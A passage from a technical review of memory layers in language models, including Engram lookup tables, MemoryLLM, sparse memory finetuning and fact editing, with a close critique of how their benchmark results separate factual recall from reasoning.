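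At this scale, five eighths of the feed-forward parameters can lose all access to the context with little effect on perplexity, if the model is trained that way from the start. Access to context in the other three eighths accounts for most of the difference between MemoryLLM and an ordinary transformer. This is consistent with an ordinary layer doing much of its work from the current token alone and a smaller but important part from context. But an ordinary layer may not divide its work this way, even though a model trained under the restriction can.

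Jaiswal and colleagues describe the module that reads the context as purely linear. If it is, nearly all nonlinear processing of context takes place in attention, which would make the results especially informative. But a linear map from h numbers to h numbers needs only h² parameters, and extra matrices would not let it compute anything new. Results improved when the module grew from h² to 3h² parameters, which suggests that either it has a nonlinearity or the redundant matrices make training easier.

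### Engram: looking up short sequences

A single token is a poor address for most facts. If capitalization is ignored, "great" has the same entry in "Alexander the Great" and "a great pity". *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Peking University and the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, therefore uses the last two tokens and the last three tokens as addresses in a memory called Engram.

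Engram first merges tokens that differ only in details like capitalization or a leading space, so "Apple" and " apple" get the same number. This reduces a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens by 23 percent. That still leaves far too many possible three-token sequences to give each its own row in a table, so Engram uses hashing, a fixed arithmetic rule that turns each sequence into a row number. Because different sequences sometimes share a row, Engram uses eight tables for each sequence length, each with a different rule, and joins the rows it finds.

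A simplified example shows why several tables help. Suppose there are two tables, with five and seven rows, and the rule picks a row by dividing a sequence's number by the table's number of rows and taking the remainder. Sequence 12 gets row 2 of the first table and row 5 of the second. Sequence 17 also gets row 2 of the first table, but row 3 of the second, so the joined rows differ. Two sequences share both rows only if their numbers differ by a multiple of 35.

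With two sequence lengths and eight tables for each, Engram joins 16 rows into one vector e. It then compares e with the hidden state h to decide how much of the result to use:

$$\alpha = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{norm}(h)\cdot\mathrm{norm}(W_K e)}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad u = \alpha\, W_V e.$$

W_K and W_V are trained matrices, norm rescales a vector to a standard size, and σ here is the sigmoid, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The result, α, is the gate, and a small difference in direction between the two vectors can open or close it. For example, if hidden states have 2,560 numbers and we ignore trained scale factors, a cosine of 0.1 gives a gate of about 0.99, while a cosine of −0.1 gives about 0.01.

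The context thus affects Engram's output but not its address. For a given sequence of tokens, it can change only the strength of W_V e, not its direction. The models in the paper keep four parallel hidden states, or branches, at each position, each with its own gate, so this strength can differ between branches. Removing the gate made the validation loss clearly worse, so some use of context seems to matter here, as it did in Flex-MemoryLLM.

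The last step is a short convolution, which adds a filtered mix of the gated vectors from the current position and the positions three, six and nine tokens earlier. With three-token addresses, these four positions cover the last twelve tokens. Removing the convolution made little difference.

Engram adds its output to the hidden state before a block's attention and does not replace any layer. In the main experiment, Cheng and colleagues started from a mixture-of-experts model and reduced the number of routed experts, those the router chooses among, from 72 to 55. They used the freed 5.7 billion parameters for Engram modules in blocks 2 and 15 of 30. The experiment therefore tests whether some expert parameters are more useful in a lookup table, not whether a model could do without feed-forward layers.

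### Trading experts for table rows

Cheng and colleagues looked for the best division by training models with equal total parameters and equal computation per token. They varied only how the parameters that a given token does not use were split between unselected experts and table rows. In models with 9.9 billion parameters, the loss fell from 1.7248 with experts alone to 1.7109 with about 80 percent of those parameters in experts and the rest in table rows, which lowers perplexity by about 1.4 percent. The best split was nearly the same in models with 5.7 billion parameters.

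The models did about as well with only about 40 percent of the budget in experts as with all of it in experts. At that split, the smaller model had 46 experts instead of 106. More than half of the unselected expert parameters were therefore no more useful for predicting text than rows chosen by two or three tokens. Much of what the original experts did may also have been to respond to local token patterns, although the experiment does not show this directly.

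Putting still more of the budget into tables made the loss worse. Cheng and colleagues take this as a sign that memory cannot replace context-dependent computation. But the budget covers only the parameters that a given token leaves unused, so a model with the whole budget in tables would still do as much feed-forward computation per token. It would keep its feed-forward layers but lose the choice between experts. Diminishing returns from larger tables could also explain part of the rise in loss. In a separate experiment, the model stayed fixed while the table beside it grew from 258,000 to 10 million slots. The loss fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of slots, so each added slot helped less.

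The best division of parameters may also depend on whether it is judged by loss or by accuracy on benchmarks. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) describes tests in which the Qwen team at Alibaba added a similar table to its own model. Larger tables kept lowering the loss, but accuracy on benchmarks levelled off. With a fixed number of parameters, the division with the lowest loss was not the one with the highest accuracy. DeepSeek's curve uses only loss, so the share of memory at its lowest point may not be the one that makes a model most capable.

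Cheng and colleagues then trained the larger models on 262 billion tokens. Each of the four models in the table uses 3.8 billion active parameters. The middle two also have the same number of total parameters, so comparing them holds both total size and computation per token fixed.

| Benchmark | Dense, 4.1B | Mixture of experts, 26.7B | Engram, 26.7B | Engram, 39.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 33.0 | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
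| PopQA | 15.1 | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |
| MMLU | 48.6 | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 42.8 | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| MATH | 15.2 | 28.3 | 30.7 | 30.6 |
| HumanEval | 26.8 | 37.8 | 40.8 | 38.4 |
| Winogrande | 64.0 | 67.6 | 67.8 | 68.1 |

The version with equal total parameters did better than the mixture of experts on every benchmark here. On PopQA, which asks about little-known people and works, the gain was only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. The gain was 3.0 points on MMLU (the paper's abstract gives 3.4) and 5.0 on BIG-Bench Hard. A simple memory account would not predict a larger gain on hard reasoning tasks than on obscure facts.

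The factual gains may be small because the removed experts also stored facts, so moving parameters from experts to a table would change where the facts are stored more than how many the model can hold. Enlarging the table while keeping the same experts raised PopQA by another 1.8 points and TriviaQA by 1.1, but left MMLU and MATH almost unchanged and lowered HumanEval. Cheng and colleagues think the larger model had not trained long enough to use its whole table.

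### Does lookup free the early layers?

Cheng and colleagues argue that reasoning improves because the table supplies the meaning of common sequences at once, so early layers don't have to assemble it and later layers can start on harder work sooner. An ordinary transformer needs several layers to recognise a name. In an earlier analysis they cite, a model read "Diana, Princess of Wales". At the token "Wales", the first layers represented a country, the next ones a royal title, and only the sixth represented Diana.

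To test this, they compared how the two equally large models represented named entities at each depth. They used centered kernel alignment, which measures how similarly two layers arrange the same set of inputs. Layer 5 of the Engram model was most similar to about layer 12 of the mixture-of-experts model. They also applied the output step to intermediate hidden states, and the Engram model's early layers gave predictions closer to its final ones than the mixture-of-experts model's early layers did.

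These results support the claim that the model recognises names earlier. They are weaker evidence that it uses the saved layers to reason, because neither test examines what the later layers do with the extra depth. The similarity test also covered only the last token of each name, where a table of short sequences should help most. The early predictions could have a simpler explanation, since a vector that depends on the last three tokens can directly raise the probability of the words that often follow them.

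The best position for the memory gives some further support. When Cheng and colleagues put a single Engram module into a 12-layer model, it worked best in layer 2 and less well the deeper they placed it. The product-key memories of Lample and colleagues worked best near the top of the model, which makes sense because they need context to form their queries. Engram needs context only for its gate, and one round of attention seems to be enough for that. But more layers can use a vector that is added early, so the advantage of layer 2 doesn't prove that lookup saves the model work.

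A better behavioural test compares the models on long texts. Cheng and colleagues argue that a table also relieves attention of combining neighbouring tokens, which leaves more of its capacity for distant ones. To rule out a general advantage in prediction, they compared the finished mixture-of-experts model with a version of the Engram model from earlier in training that had the same loss. Both then received equal further training on long texts. When several pieces of information were hidden in a long text, the Engram model found 97.0 percent of them and the mixture of experts found 84.2 percent. On following variables through a chain of assignments, the Engram model scored 87.2 and the mixture of experts scored 77.0. The gains therefore cannot come simply from better overall prediction, and they fit the idea that attention has less local work to do. They do not show whether the model also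 gained depth for reasoning.

### When other researchers tried it

*Think Twice* (Vollmer, 2026) reports the clearest failure to reproduce the benefit, in two models that one researcher built from scratch. The larger had 10.2 billion parameters plus 1.8 billion in tables for sequences of two and three tokens. In both models, training almost completely closed the gates on the memory. After pretraining on 805 billion tokens, the average gate value was at most 0.0031 at each place where the memory entered, and deleting the tables from the finished larger model changed its loss by less than 0.001 nats.

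Vollmer suggests two reasons. The first two layers already contained short convolutions that combine neighbouring tokens, which may have made the table redundant. The tables were also small for so much text, with about 1.7 million rows each, so common and rare sequences often shared a row.

The first reason would fit DeepSeek's account, since a table can't free early layers from work they already do easily. But the Qwen model also has short convolutions in its early layers, and it makes considerable use of its table. A difference in the gate may matter more. Engram's gate compares the hidden state with the retrieved entry, whereas Vollmer's compares it with a fixed trained vector and adds a trained bias. Vollmer's gate therefore can't distinguish a relevant entry from one that comes from a collision, and lowering the bias closes the gate for every token at once. An error in the training setup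 also meant that the intended optimizer never ran. The experiment shows that such a memory can fail, but it isn't a close replication of Engram.

*Does Engram Do Memory Retrieval in Autoregressive Image Generation?* (2026) raises a different objection. It adapts the memory to a model that generates images piece by piece, with addresses that depend on neighbouring pieces. In one control, the model is trained from scratch with a table of fixed random numbers. The paper concludes that most of the benefit comes from the extra gated path through the network, and that learned table contents add only a small refinement.

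A random table still gives the network information, because each row acts as a label for the pattern that led to it, and the trained matrices after the table can learn to respond to that label. The control therefore separates the effect of learned contents from that of the addressing scheme, but doesn't remove the lookup. Images of common objects may also offer few isolated facts to store, so repeating the control with a language model and testing its factual recall would be useful.

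Two large released language models already provide good evidence that table contents matter. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a DeepSeek model with 552 billion parameters in its main network and 196 billion in two Engram modules. The model also looks up four-token sequences, which had slightly hurt performance in the smaller experiments, and drops the convolution because the gain did not justify the complexity. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the model in *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture*, has 125 billion parameters plus 51 billion in a single n-gram layer, a table for short token sequences. Because the addresses are fixed, the system can fetch rows from ordinary computer memory before a layer needs them. *NGM* (2026) also lists LongCat-Flash-Lite, L³ and MeKi among models with learned memories for tokens or short sequences.

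Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Gate Decide*, independently examined both released models. In one test, they stored the DeepSeek model's tables with about one bit per number instead of eight. The model's PopQA score fell by 3.9 points from 52.4 percent. It fell by 6.2 points for the least-known quarter of the subjects but only 1.5 for the best-known quarter. When only the gates used the coarse tables, the score did not fall, and when only the retrieved values used them, it fell by 4.0 points. The precise contents of the rows therefore matter for rare facts, which the side-path explanation from image generation would not predict.

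In one of their examples, the DeepSeek model was asked who wrote *The Pianoplayers*. It correctly named Anthony Burgess with its original tables but gave another writer with the coarse ones. The recorded gate was 0.035 at the word "The", but between 0.20 and 0.26 at the three tokens of "Pianoplayers". The table seems to supply information about the book at its title, leaving the rest of the network to pick out the author.

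Context still affects how strongly the model uses a row. Chen and colleagues measured this strength as the sum of the squared gates of the four branches. For the row read at "a good", the sum was 57 times as high in "key to a good holiday" as in "there is a good and clear reason". The address was the same both times, so the whole difference came from the hidden state.

In every layer and type of text they measured, the gate tended to be smaller for more frequent sequences. This seems to conflict with the idea that lookup mainly saves early layers from assembling common phrases. Cheng and colleagues had seen strong gates on formulaic phrases such as "By the way" as well as on names. Chen and colleagues report that a much smaller Engram model, trained on only 82 million tokens, favoured frequent sequences, but less and less as training went on. A model may first use its table for common phrases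 and later, once its other layers handle those well, for rare names and facts.

Later designs have tried to improve the addresses. In *Tensorizing Engram*, Zhou, Gu and colleagues object that Engram's separate tables give overlapping sequences, such as "of Wales" and "Princess of Wales", unrelated rows, so the sequences can't share what they have in common. Their version builds sequence entries from shared parts, and Chen and colleagues report that it matches Engram's loss with 20 to 27 percent fewer memory parameters. Another design in Chen and colleagues' overview, Lngram, replaces the token address with a code that the model learns from its hidden states, and improves quality with the same number of parameters. If that advantage holds in larger models, a strict token address limits the quality of a memory, even though it makes the memory easier to interpret.

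## What is lost when the memory is switched off or rewritten

On TriviaQA, the model with an Engram table did slightly better than a mixture-of-experts model of the same size. We can't tell from their scores where either model's facts are stored, because training can put the same fact into a table row in one model and into an expert in the other.

A more direct test is to change a trained model's memory, leave every other weight alone and repeat the same questions. Any difference in the answers must then come from the change. Switching the memory off tests whether the model depends on it, while writing a new fact into it tests whether it can hold that fact in a form the rest of the network can use.

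### Switching off Engram

Cheng and colleagues suppressed the output of Engram's tables in a trained model and changed nothing else. On factual benchmarks, the model kept 29 to 44 percent of its original score, with the lowest figure on TriviaQA. On reading comprehension, where the question comes with a passage, it kept 81 to 93 percent. The researchers conclude that the tables are the main store of the model's factual knowledge, while reading comprehension relies mostly on attention.

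The TriviaQA score fell from about 51 to about 15 when the table was switched off. The remaining model had 21 billion parameters but scored less than half as much as the dense model with 4.1 billion, which reached 33.0. The loss is far larger than the 1.9 points that the table had added over the mixture of experts. Evidently the table had taken over functions that experts perform in a model without one, and the rest of the network had not learned to perform them.

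The table may have been storing facts, or it may have been recognising names. For example, a table row might identify "Princess of Wales" as Diana, while experts in later layers hold the facts about her. With the table off, the experts would receive a hidden state that represents little more than the country of Wales, and the model would fail to give facts it still contains. Reading comprehension would suffer less, since the model can often find the answer by matching words in the passage. The suppression test therefore can't distinguish between the two explanations.

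The model never trained without its memory, so suppressing it gives the later layers inputs unlike any in training. Cheng and colleagues discuss only the two extremes, factual knowledge and reading comprehension, because this mismatch could add noise to results on tasks that mix several abilities. They leave out mathematics, code and general reasoning, so the test does not show how much Engram's gains on those tasks depend on the table.

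The mismatch is sometimes harmless. When Vollmer deleted the tables from the larger of his finished models, the most likely next token stayed the same at 97.65 percent of positions. In that model, the memory's contribution was less than 1 percent of the length of the hidden state vector, so the later layers received almost the same input. Engram's collapse on factual questions at least shows that the network relied on its table.

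The percentages for TriviaQA and RACE are not directly comparable, because guessing raises scores on RACE. TriviaQA requires the model to write out an answer, so a model that knows nothing scores about zero. RACE, one of the reading tests, offers four choices, so a model that guesses gets 25 percent. The smaller Engram model scored 78.2 on the harder part of RACE, so guessing alone would count as keeping 32 percent of that score. If this was the test on which the model kept 81 percent, it kept 72 percent of its lead over guessing. That is still far more than the 29 percent it kept on TriviaQA, so the contrast holds, but it is smaller after correcting for guessing.

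### Turning down the feed-forward layers of MemoryLLM

Jaiswal and colleagues gradually weakened the memory in MemoryLLM by multiplying the output of every feed-forward layer by a factor that they lowered from 1.0 to 0.5. The same scaling did more damage to an ordinary transformer. MemoryLLM's feed-forward layers read only the current token's embedding, so scaling one down cannot change the output of another. In an ordinary transformer it can, because each layer reads a hidden state that includes the output of earlier layers.

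They concluded that this hurt recall more than reasoning. They counted the first three tests in this table as recall and the other four as reasoning. The last column shows how much of its lead over guessing the model lost.

| Test | Guessing | Factor 1.0 | Factor 0.8 | Factor 0.5 | Score lost at 0.5 | Lead lost at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | about 0 | 36.1 | 35.5 | 10.9 | 70% | 70% |
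| ARC-Easy | 25 | 51.6 | 44.1 | 31.7 | 39% | 75% |
| "SiQA" | 25 | 78.3 | 72.6 | 53.8 | 31% | 46% |
| HellaSwag | 25 | 37.2 | 37.5 | 33.0 | 11% | 35% |
| PIQA | 50 | 70.2 | 70.6 | 68.0 | 3% | 11% |
| Winogrande | 50 | 52.3 | 51.8 | 50.1 | 4% | – |
| BoolQ | 50 | 62.1 | 61.6 | 61.3 | 1% | – |

Winogrande and BoolQ cannot support the conclusion, because the model's scores on them had almost no room to fall. With 1,267 Winogrande questions, chance alone moves a score by a point or two, so 52.3 is barely distinguishable from guessing. BoolQ asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, and about 62 percent of the answers are "yes", so a program that always answered "yes" would have matched the model with its memory intact.

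The recall group has problems too. LAMBADA consists of passages whose last word people can guess from the whole passage but not from the final sentence alone, so it depends on context at least as much as on stored facts. The paper never spells out "SiQA", which could mean Social IQa, a three-choice test about social situations, or SciQ, a set of four-choice science questions. The score of 78.3 fits SciQ much better. Models of this size usually score not far above one third on Social IQa, while small models in *Lngram* (2026) score between 65 and 71 percent on SciQ, with Winogrande scores close to MemoryLLM's. The table therefore uses 25 percent as the guessing rate for SiQA. If Jaiswal and colleagues ran SciQ in the usual way, with its passages, it tests reading more than recall.

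This leaves ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions without a passage, to compare with HellaSwag and PIQA. The comparison is fairest at a factor of 0.8, where perplexity on WikiText-2 is only 5 percent higher. At 0.5, perplexity more than doubles, so the model has become worse at language in general. At 0.8, the ARC-Easy score falls by 7.4 points, while the HellaSwag and PIQA scores don't fall. The token-only layers therefore seem to matter more for answering science questions than for picking a plausible continuation. This isn't a clean division between recall and reasoning, though, since PIQA's questions about everyday objects also require knowledge from training.

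### Writing new facts into a few slots

A model that trains further on new material often loses some of what it knew before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Ordinary fine-tuning changes weights that the model uses for everything. If a memory layer keeps different facts in different slots, researchers should be able to write a new fact into a few slots and leave the others intact.

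Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, tested rewriting the memory in a model with 1.3 billion parameters, not counting the memory itself. They replaced the feed-forward layer in the middle of the model with a product-key memory of a million slots. At each training step, they updated only the values of a few slots and froze everything else, including the keys.

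Their rule for choosing slots comes from document search. It favours slots that the new text reads often and that ordinary pretraining text reads rarely. If c(i) is the number of times the current batch reads slot i, C is the total number of reads, and n(i) is the number of 1,000 background batches that read the slot at least once, the score is

$$\frac{c(i)}{C}\,\log\frac{1001}{n(i)+1}.$$

Suppose the batch reads one slot 40 times, but 900 of the background batches read it too. The batch reads another slot only 10 times, but four background batches use it. The logarithm is about 0.105 for the first slot and 5.3 for the second. Multiplying each by its number of reads gives the second slot a score nearly 13 times as high. The first slot probably helps with something general, such as grammar, and changing it would affect many other texts.

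The model then learned 1,000 facts from TriviaQA one after another. Each step used 64 paraphrases of a single fact and updated at most 500 memory slots. Lin and colleagues compared this method with full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, and with LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the frozen weights. To measure forgetting, they tested the model on Natural Questions. Its score fell by 89 percent with full fine-tuning, 71 percent with LoRA and 11 percent with the sparse updates, which taught the new facts at least as well as the other two methods.

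The methods used different optimizers, the rules that turn an error into a change of weights, because Lin and colleagues picked the best one for each method. For sparse updating, their own method, that was plain gradient descent. When they used it for the other methods too, full fine-tuning scored 0.65 on the new facts and LoRA scored 0.58. Sparse updating scored above 0.7, so the optimizer does not explain its advantage. With gradient descent, the score on Natural Questions was 0.01 after full fine-tuning and 0.09 after LoRA, compared with 0.14 in runs that hardly changed the model.

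Having a memory layer was not enough to prevent forgetting. Updating every slot that a batch read taught the model about as much as updating only the selected slots, but made it forget more. Fine-tuning all the memory model's weights made it forget much more. Lin and colleagues suggest that some slots serve general purposes like syntax. If so, a trained memory holds more than facts, and the selection rule reduces forgetting by avoiding slots that many texts use.

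The memory spreads each fact over many slots, though these are a tiny fraction of the total. For each fact, the researchers counted the slots that the model read both in every paraphrase and in the question, typically 100 to 500. The length of a swimmer's ban for manipulating a drugs test had 477 shared slots, but updating 25 per step was enough for the model to answer correctly. A fact about the first US-born winner of golf's British Open needed 100 of its 193 shared slots.

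Everything else stayed frozen, so whatever the model learned must be in the values of the updated slots. This is much stronger evidence of storage than a benchmark comparison, but any sufficiently flexible set of trainable weights, including LoRA's matrices, could pass the same test. The memory differs from other trainable weights in how little else changes when researchers write to it.

A smaller replication found a less favourable trade-off. Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, added memories to three layers of a finished model with half a billion parameters. They first trained the memories on general conversations and then taught the model to answer medical exam questions. These are the results with one of their two rules for choosing slots:

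| Method | Medical questions | WikiText perplexity | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.4 | 13.1 | 25.6 |
| Sparse updates, memory beside the feed-forward layers | 36.9 | 12.7 | 25.2 |
| Sparse updates, memory in their place | 35.4 | 16.6 | 17.9 |
| LoRA | 39.0 | 15.5 | 19.3 |
| Full fine-tuning | 39.8 | 18.9 | 16.3 |

The memory beside the feed-forward layers preserved old abilities almost perfectly, but the model gained only 2.5 points on the new task, about half as much as with the other methods. Training LoRA more gently would also reduce both learning and forgetting, and the table has only one setting for each method, so it can't show whether the memory causes less forgetting for the same amount of learning. Lin and colleagues tried many settings and found that sparse updating produced more learning for a given amount of forgetting. Their memory was part of the model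 from the start of pretraining and had about 60 times as many slots per layer, so the rest of the network had much more opportunity to learn to use it.

The best rule for choosing slots may depend on the new material. In *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) compared Lin and colleagues' rule with one that measures how unusual a slot's use is. Lin's rule preserved performance on Natural Questions better when the model learned from TriviaQA, while the new rule worked better with SimpleQA, another set of factual questions. Gupta and colleagues suggest that repeatedly updating the most heavily read slots can damage facts already stored there.

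### Slots that change while the model reads

Fast-weight Product Key Memory, the layer that Zhao and Jones built, needs no separate training stage to store something new. As the model reads, each token searches 262,144 slots and retrieves a weighted sum of eight values. The layer compares this sum, v̂, with a target vector v that it computes from the next token. After each stretch of text, it moves the values it used towards their targets. If only one token has read slot i, the change is

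$$V_i \leftarrow V_i + g\,s_i\,(v-\hat{v}),$$

where sᵢ is the slot's weight in the sum and g is a gate between 0 and 1. If several tokens have read the slot, the layer averages their changes.

With one selected slot and an open gate, a single update would store the target exactly. With eight equally weighted slots, each slot moves by an eighth of the error and contributes an eighth of its new value to the sum, so one update removes only an eighth of the error. Four updates would remove about 41 percent. This may be one reason why the model found hidden numbers much more reliably after several readings, though in many cases the second reading alone brought accuracy above 50 percent.

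Zhao and Jones also recorded which piece of text had last updated each slot, a check that ordinary weights do not allow. In one example, the model had to produce the number 964876, and most of the slots it read while producing the answer traced back to the correct digit in the text. Some traced back to other numbers or unrelated words, but the combined output was still right. The same method retrieved numbers from texts of 128,000 tokens, although the model had trained on sequences of about 4,000.

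Writing new information to the memory slots can erase what they held before. Zhao and Jones gave the model four million tokens from each of six fields in turn, including law, mathematics and medicine, changing only its memory. The model's predictions improved in each field after processing that field's text, but the gains often disappeared once it moved on to the next. Zhao and Jones's layer has no equivalent of Lin and colleagues' rule for leaving certain slots unchanged.

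Models that could attend to the whole text made little use of the memory, and their gates stayed close to zero. Whether a network relies on a memory therefore depends on what its other parts can already do, so a low gate does not show that the slots cannot store information.

### Writing a fact and taking it out again

Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026) combined both kinds of intervention in *EngramEdit*. They changed facts in LongCat-Flash-Lite, a released model with a memory for short token sequences, by rewriting only rows of that memory. Many of the new facts were deliberately false, so the model cannot have learned them in pretraining.

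For each fact, the method first generates several ways of phrasing it. It then searches for a vector that, when added to the memory's output at the last token of the subject's name, makes the model predict the new answer. Finally, it spreads this change over the rows that the phrasings use, with a larger penalty for changing rows that other texts are likely to read. Suppose that the output must rise by 1 and is the sum of two rows, a common one with a penalty of 1 and a rare one with a penalty of 0.1. Minimising

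$$(u_1+u_2-1)^2 + u_1^2 + 0.1\,u_2^2$$

gives changes of about 0.08 to the common row and 0.83 to the rare one. The edit reaches 92 percent of its target and leaves the common row almost as it was.

After 2,000 edits, the edits succeeded on 99.5 percent of the original prompts and 97.0 percent of new paraphrases. Performance on unrelated facts fell only from 86.8 to 85.2 percent. About 2 percent of the paraphrases used none of the rows changed for the relevant fact, and these accounted for half of the failures on paraphrases. We would expect this if the new fact is in the changed rows and the model can reach it only through them.

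Cai and colleagues then disabled only the updates for the fact they were testing, and the edit failed almost as often as when they disabled all updates. Disabling an equal number of randomly chosen updates, for token sequences of the same lengths, had no effect, so the failures cannot come from general disruption. The Engram suppression test had no such control.

The model could also use the edited facts to answer questions that require several facts, but mainly when it wrote out its steps. With written steps, its accuracy was nearly three times that of the best competing method. Without them, it was about the same as with ordinary fine-tuning. Writing out the steps puts the names of intermediate people and places into the text, where a token-addressed memory can respond to them.

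Successful editing still does not show where the original fact was stored. MoEEdit, a method that changes experts instead of memory rows, succeeded on 99.1 percent of the original prompts in the same model, though it did worse on paraphrases and unrelated facts. Since the new answer can be written to either place, writing it to one is no evidence that pretraining stored the old answer there. Disabling an update also restores the row's earlier contents, so the return of the old answer does not show whether it came from the row or from elsewhere in the network.

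An explicit memory can therefore store specific facts that the rest of a model can read, and researchers can add or remove these facts with little effect on other knowledge. Engram's suppression test shows that recall of facts learned in pretraining depends on the memory, but it doesn't show that the memory stores those facts. A more specific test would disable only the rows for one person's name and compare the result with disabling the same number of rows for other names. If the model lost facts about that person but still recognised the name, the rows would be doing more than identifying the name.

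## Do the gains separate factual recall from reasoning?

Memory+ improved factual recall far more than common sense, as we would expect if feed-forward layers work as memory, but Engram gained more on hard reasoning tasks than on little-known facts. How much either result matters depends on what pattern of gains would separate recall from reasoning, and on which tests measure each ability.

### One-way and two-way separation

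In a one-way separation, a change such as adding a memory helps factual recall more than it helps reasoning. This can happen even if both depend on a single general quality of the model, because the factual test may be more sensitive to that quality. Suppose each unit of quality adds three points to a factual test and one point to a reasoning test. A memory that adds two units would then raise the scores by six and two points, but so would longer training or any other change that adds two units.

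A two-way separation also requires another change that helps reasoning more than recall. The clearest case is a crossover, where one model scores higher on facts and another scores higher on reasoning. A difference in the tests' sensitivity can't produce a crossover, because if both scores rise with the same general quality, the better model must be ahead on both. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation and use it to argue that two abilities rely on different parts of the brain. In a transformer, it would show that recall and reasoning depend on different resources, such as the number of distinct weights and the amount of computation. Linking one of these resources to feed-forward layers would take further evidence.

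### How researchers sort the tests

Researchers disagree about which tests measure recall. Jaiswal and colleagues classify HellaSwag and PIQA as reasoning tests, while Berges and colleagues classify them as tests of scientific and common-sense world knowledge. Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, classify HellaSwag as a memorisation test. Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, divide tests by whether they require specific knowledge or only common knowledge.

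| Test | Jaiswal and colleagues | Berges and colleagues | Nakamura and colleagues | Pouransari and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | – | facts | memorisation | specific knowledge |
| HellaSwag | reasoning | world knowledge | memorisation | specific knowledge |
| PIQA | reasoning | world knowledge | – | specific knowledge |
| ARC-Easy | recall | – | – | specific knowledge |
| LAMBADA | recall | – | – | common knowledge |
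| Winogrande | reasoning | – | – | common knowledge |

Whether a benchmark is classed as a test of reasoning or knowledge can reverse a conclusion. MemoryLLM kept its HellaSwag and PIQA scores when Jaiswal and colleagues slightly weakened its memory. That result supports the memory account if these benchmarks test reasoning, but counts against it if they test knowledge. Jaiswal and colleagues also describe recall tasks as those that rely on information stored in the feed-forward memory, which assumes part of what the experiment was meant to show.

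Pouransari and colleagues used a more explicit rule. They asked GPT-4 to rate 100 questions from each test by the stage of life at which a typical person would know all the necessary facts, from 0 (language understanding is enough) to 5 (specialised facts learned after high school). Tests with an average above 2 were classed as testing specific knowledge. The rule measures how much knowledge a question needs, but not how much reasoning.

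Some invented examples show why it is hard to sort questions into factual recall and reasoning. "In which city was Marie Curie born?" requires one fact, Warsaw. A HellaSwag-style question might describe someone pouring batter into a hot pan and offer four continuations, including one where the person turns the pancake over. Choosing it looks like inference, but a model that has read hundreds of recipes may recognise the usual next step. A PIQA-style question might be whether soap or flour helps to remove a tight ring. Someone could work this out from how soap behaves, or remember it as a household tip.

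HotpotQA questions require both factual recall and reasoning. "In which city was the first woman to win a Nobel Prize born?" requires two facts and a step that joins them, so a wrong answer could come from a failure of either recall or reasoning. MMLU covers subjects from history to mathematics, and its single average combines questions that rely more on recall with questions that rely more on reasoning. A question closer to pure reasoning would include all the necessary facts, such as "Ann is taller than Ben, and Ben is taller than Carl. Who is the shortest?"

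A clean test would use the same facts in four questions: who the first woman to win a Nobel Prize was, where Marie Curie was born, where the first woman to win a Nobel Prize was born, and that third question again with both facts in the prompt. The third question would test reasoning only for models that answered the first two correctly. All four would have the same answer format, so that guessing helped equally, and the models would have equal training data, total parameters and computation. No experiment discussed here meets all these conditions, but several come close to separating recall from reasoning.

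### Repeating layers or adding memory

A model can do more computation without storing more by running the same layers several times. Frey, Shomali and colleagues combined such loops with memory banks in *Adaptive Loops and Memory in Transformers* (2026). Their basic model had 12 layers and about 200 million parameters, and they trained it on 14 billion tokens of educational web text.

In the looped version, each block can run up to three, five or seven times. After pass t, a small router gives a probability p_t of stopping, and the block's output is a weighted sum of the hidden states after each pass:

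$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_t \Big(p_t \prod_{i<t} (1-p_i)\Big)\, h^{(t)}.$$

If the router outputs 0.2 after the first pass and 0.5 after the second, the hidden states from those passes get weights of 0.2 and 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

The memory banks are softmax lookups over trainable slots, much like persistent vectors but separate from attention. Each layer has 1,024 slots of its own and shares another 512 with the other layers. Input-dependent gates control how much each layer uses the banks. Frey and colleagues report that the banks add about 10 million parameters, although a total of 12,800 slots, with keys and values of 768 numbers each, would require nearly 20 million.

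The researchers measured performance on mathematics in bits per byte, which is lower when a model predicts the correct answers better. For common sense, they reported both bits per byte and accuracy.

| Model | Parameters | Common-sense accuracy | Common-sense bits | Mathematics bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 layers | 200M | 47.7% | 0.859 | 2.163 |
| 12 layers, wider feed-forward layers | 210M | 45.9% | 0.823 | 2.108 |
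| 12 layers, up to 3 passes | 200M | 50.1% | 0.813 | 1.687 |
| The same with memory banks | 210M | 51.1% | 0.794 | 1.616 |
| 36 layers | 332M | 52.3% | 0.780 | 1.801 |
| 36 layers, wider feed-forward layers | 480M | 53.5% | 0.749 | 1.761 |

Loops lowered the mathematics figure by 22 percent and the common-sense figure by 5 percent. Allowing seven passes instead of three improved the mathematics figure by another 1.7 percent and made the common-sense figure slightly worse. Frey and colleagues conclude that loops mainly help mathematics, while memory banks help recover common-sense performance.

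The memory-bank results don't support such a neat division. Adding the banks to the looped model improved mathematics by 4.2 percent and common sense by only about 2 percent. The table shows the best of three versions, which differed only in how far open their gates were when training began. All three did better on mathematics than the looped model without memory, but two did worse on common sense, at 47.2 and 48.1 percent. Every accuracy in the paper is a multiple of 1/128, which suggests 128 questions per test and about 1,000 in all, so differences of a point or two could be chance. Frey and colleagues never added memory to a model without loops, so the effect of memory alone is unknown.

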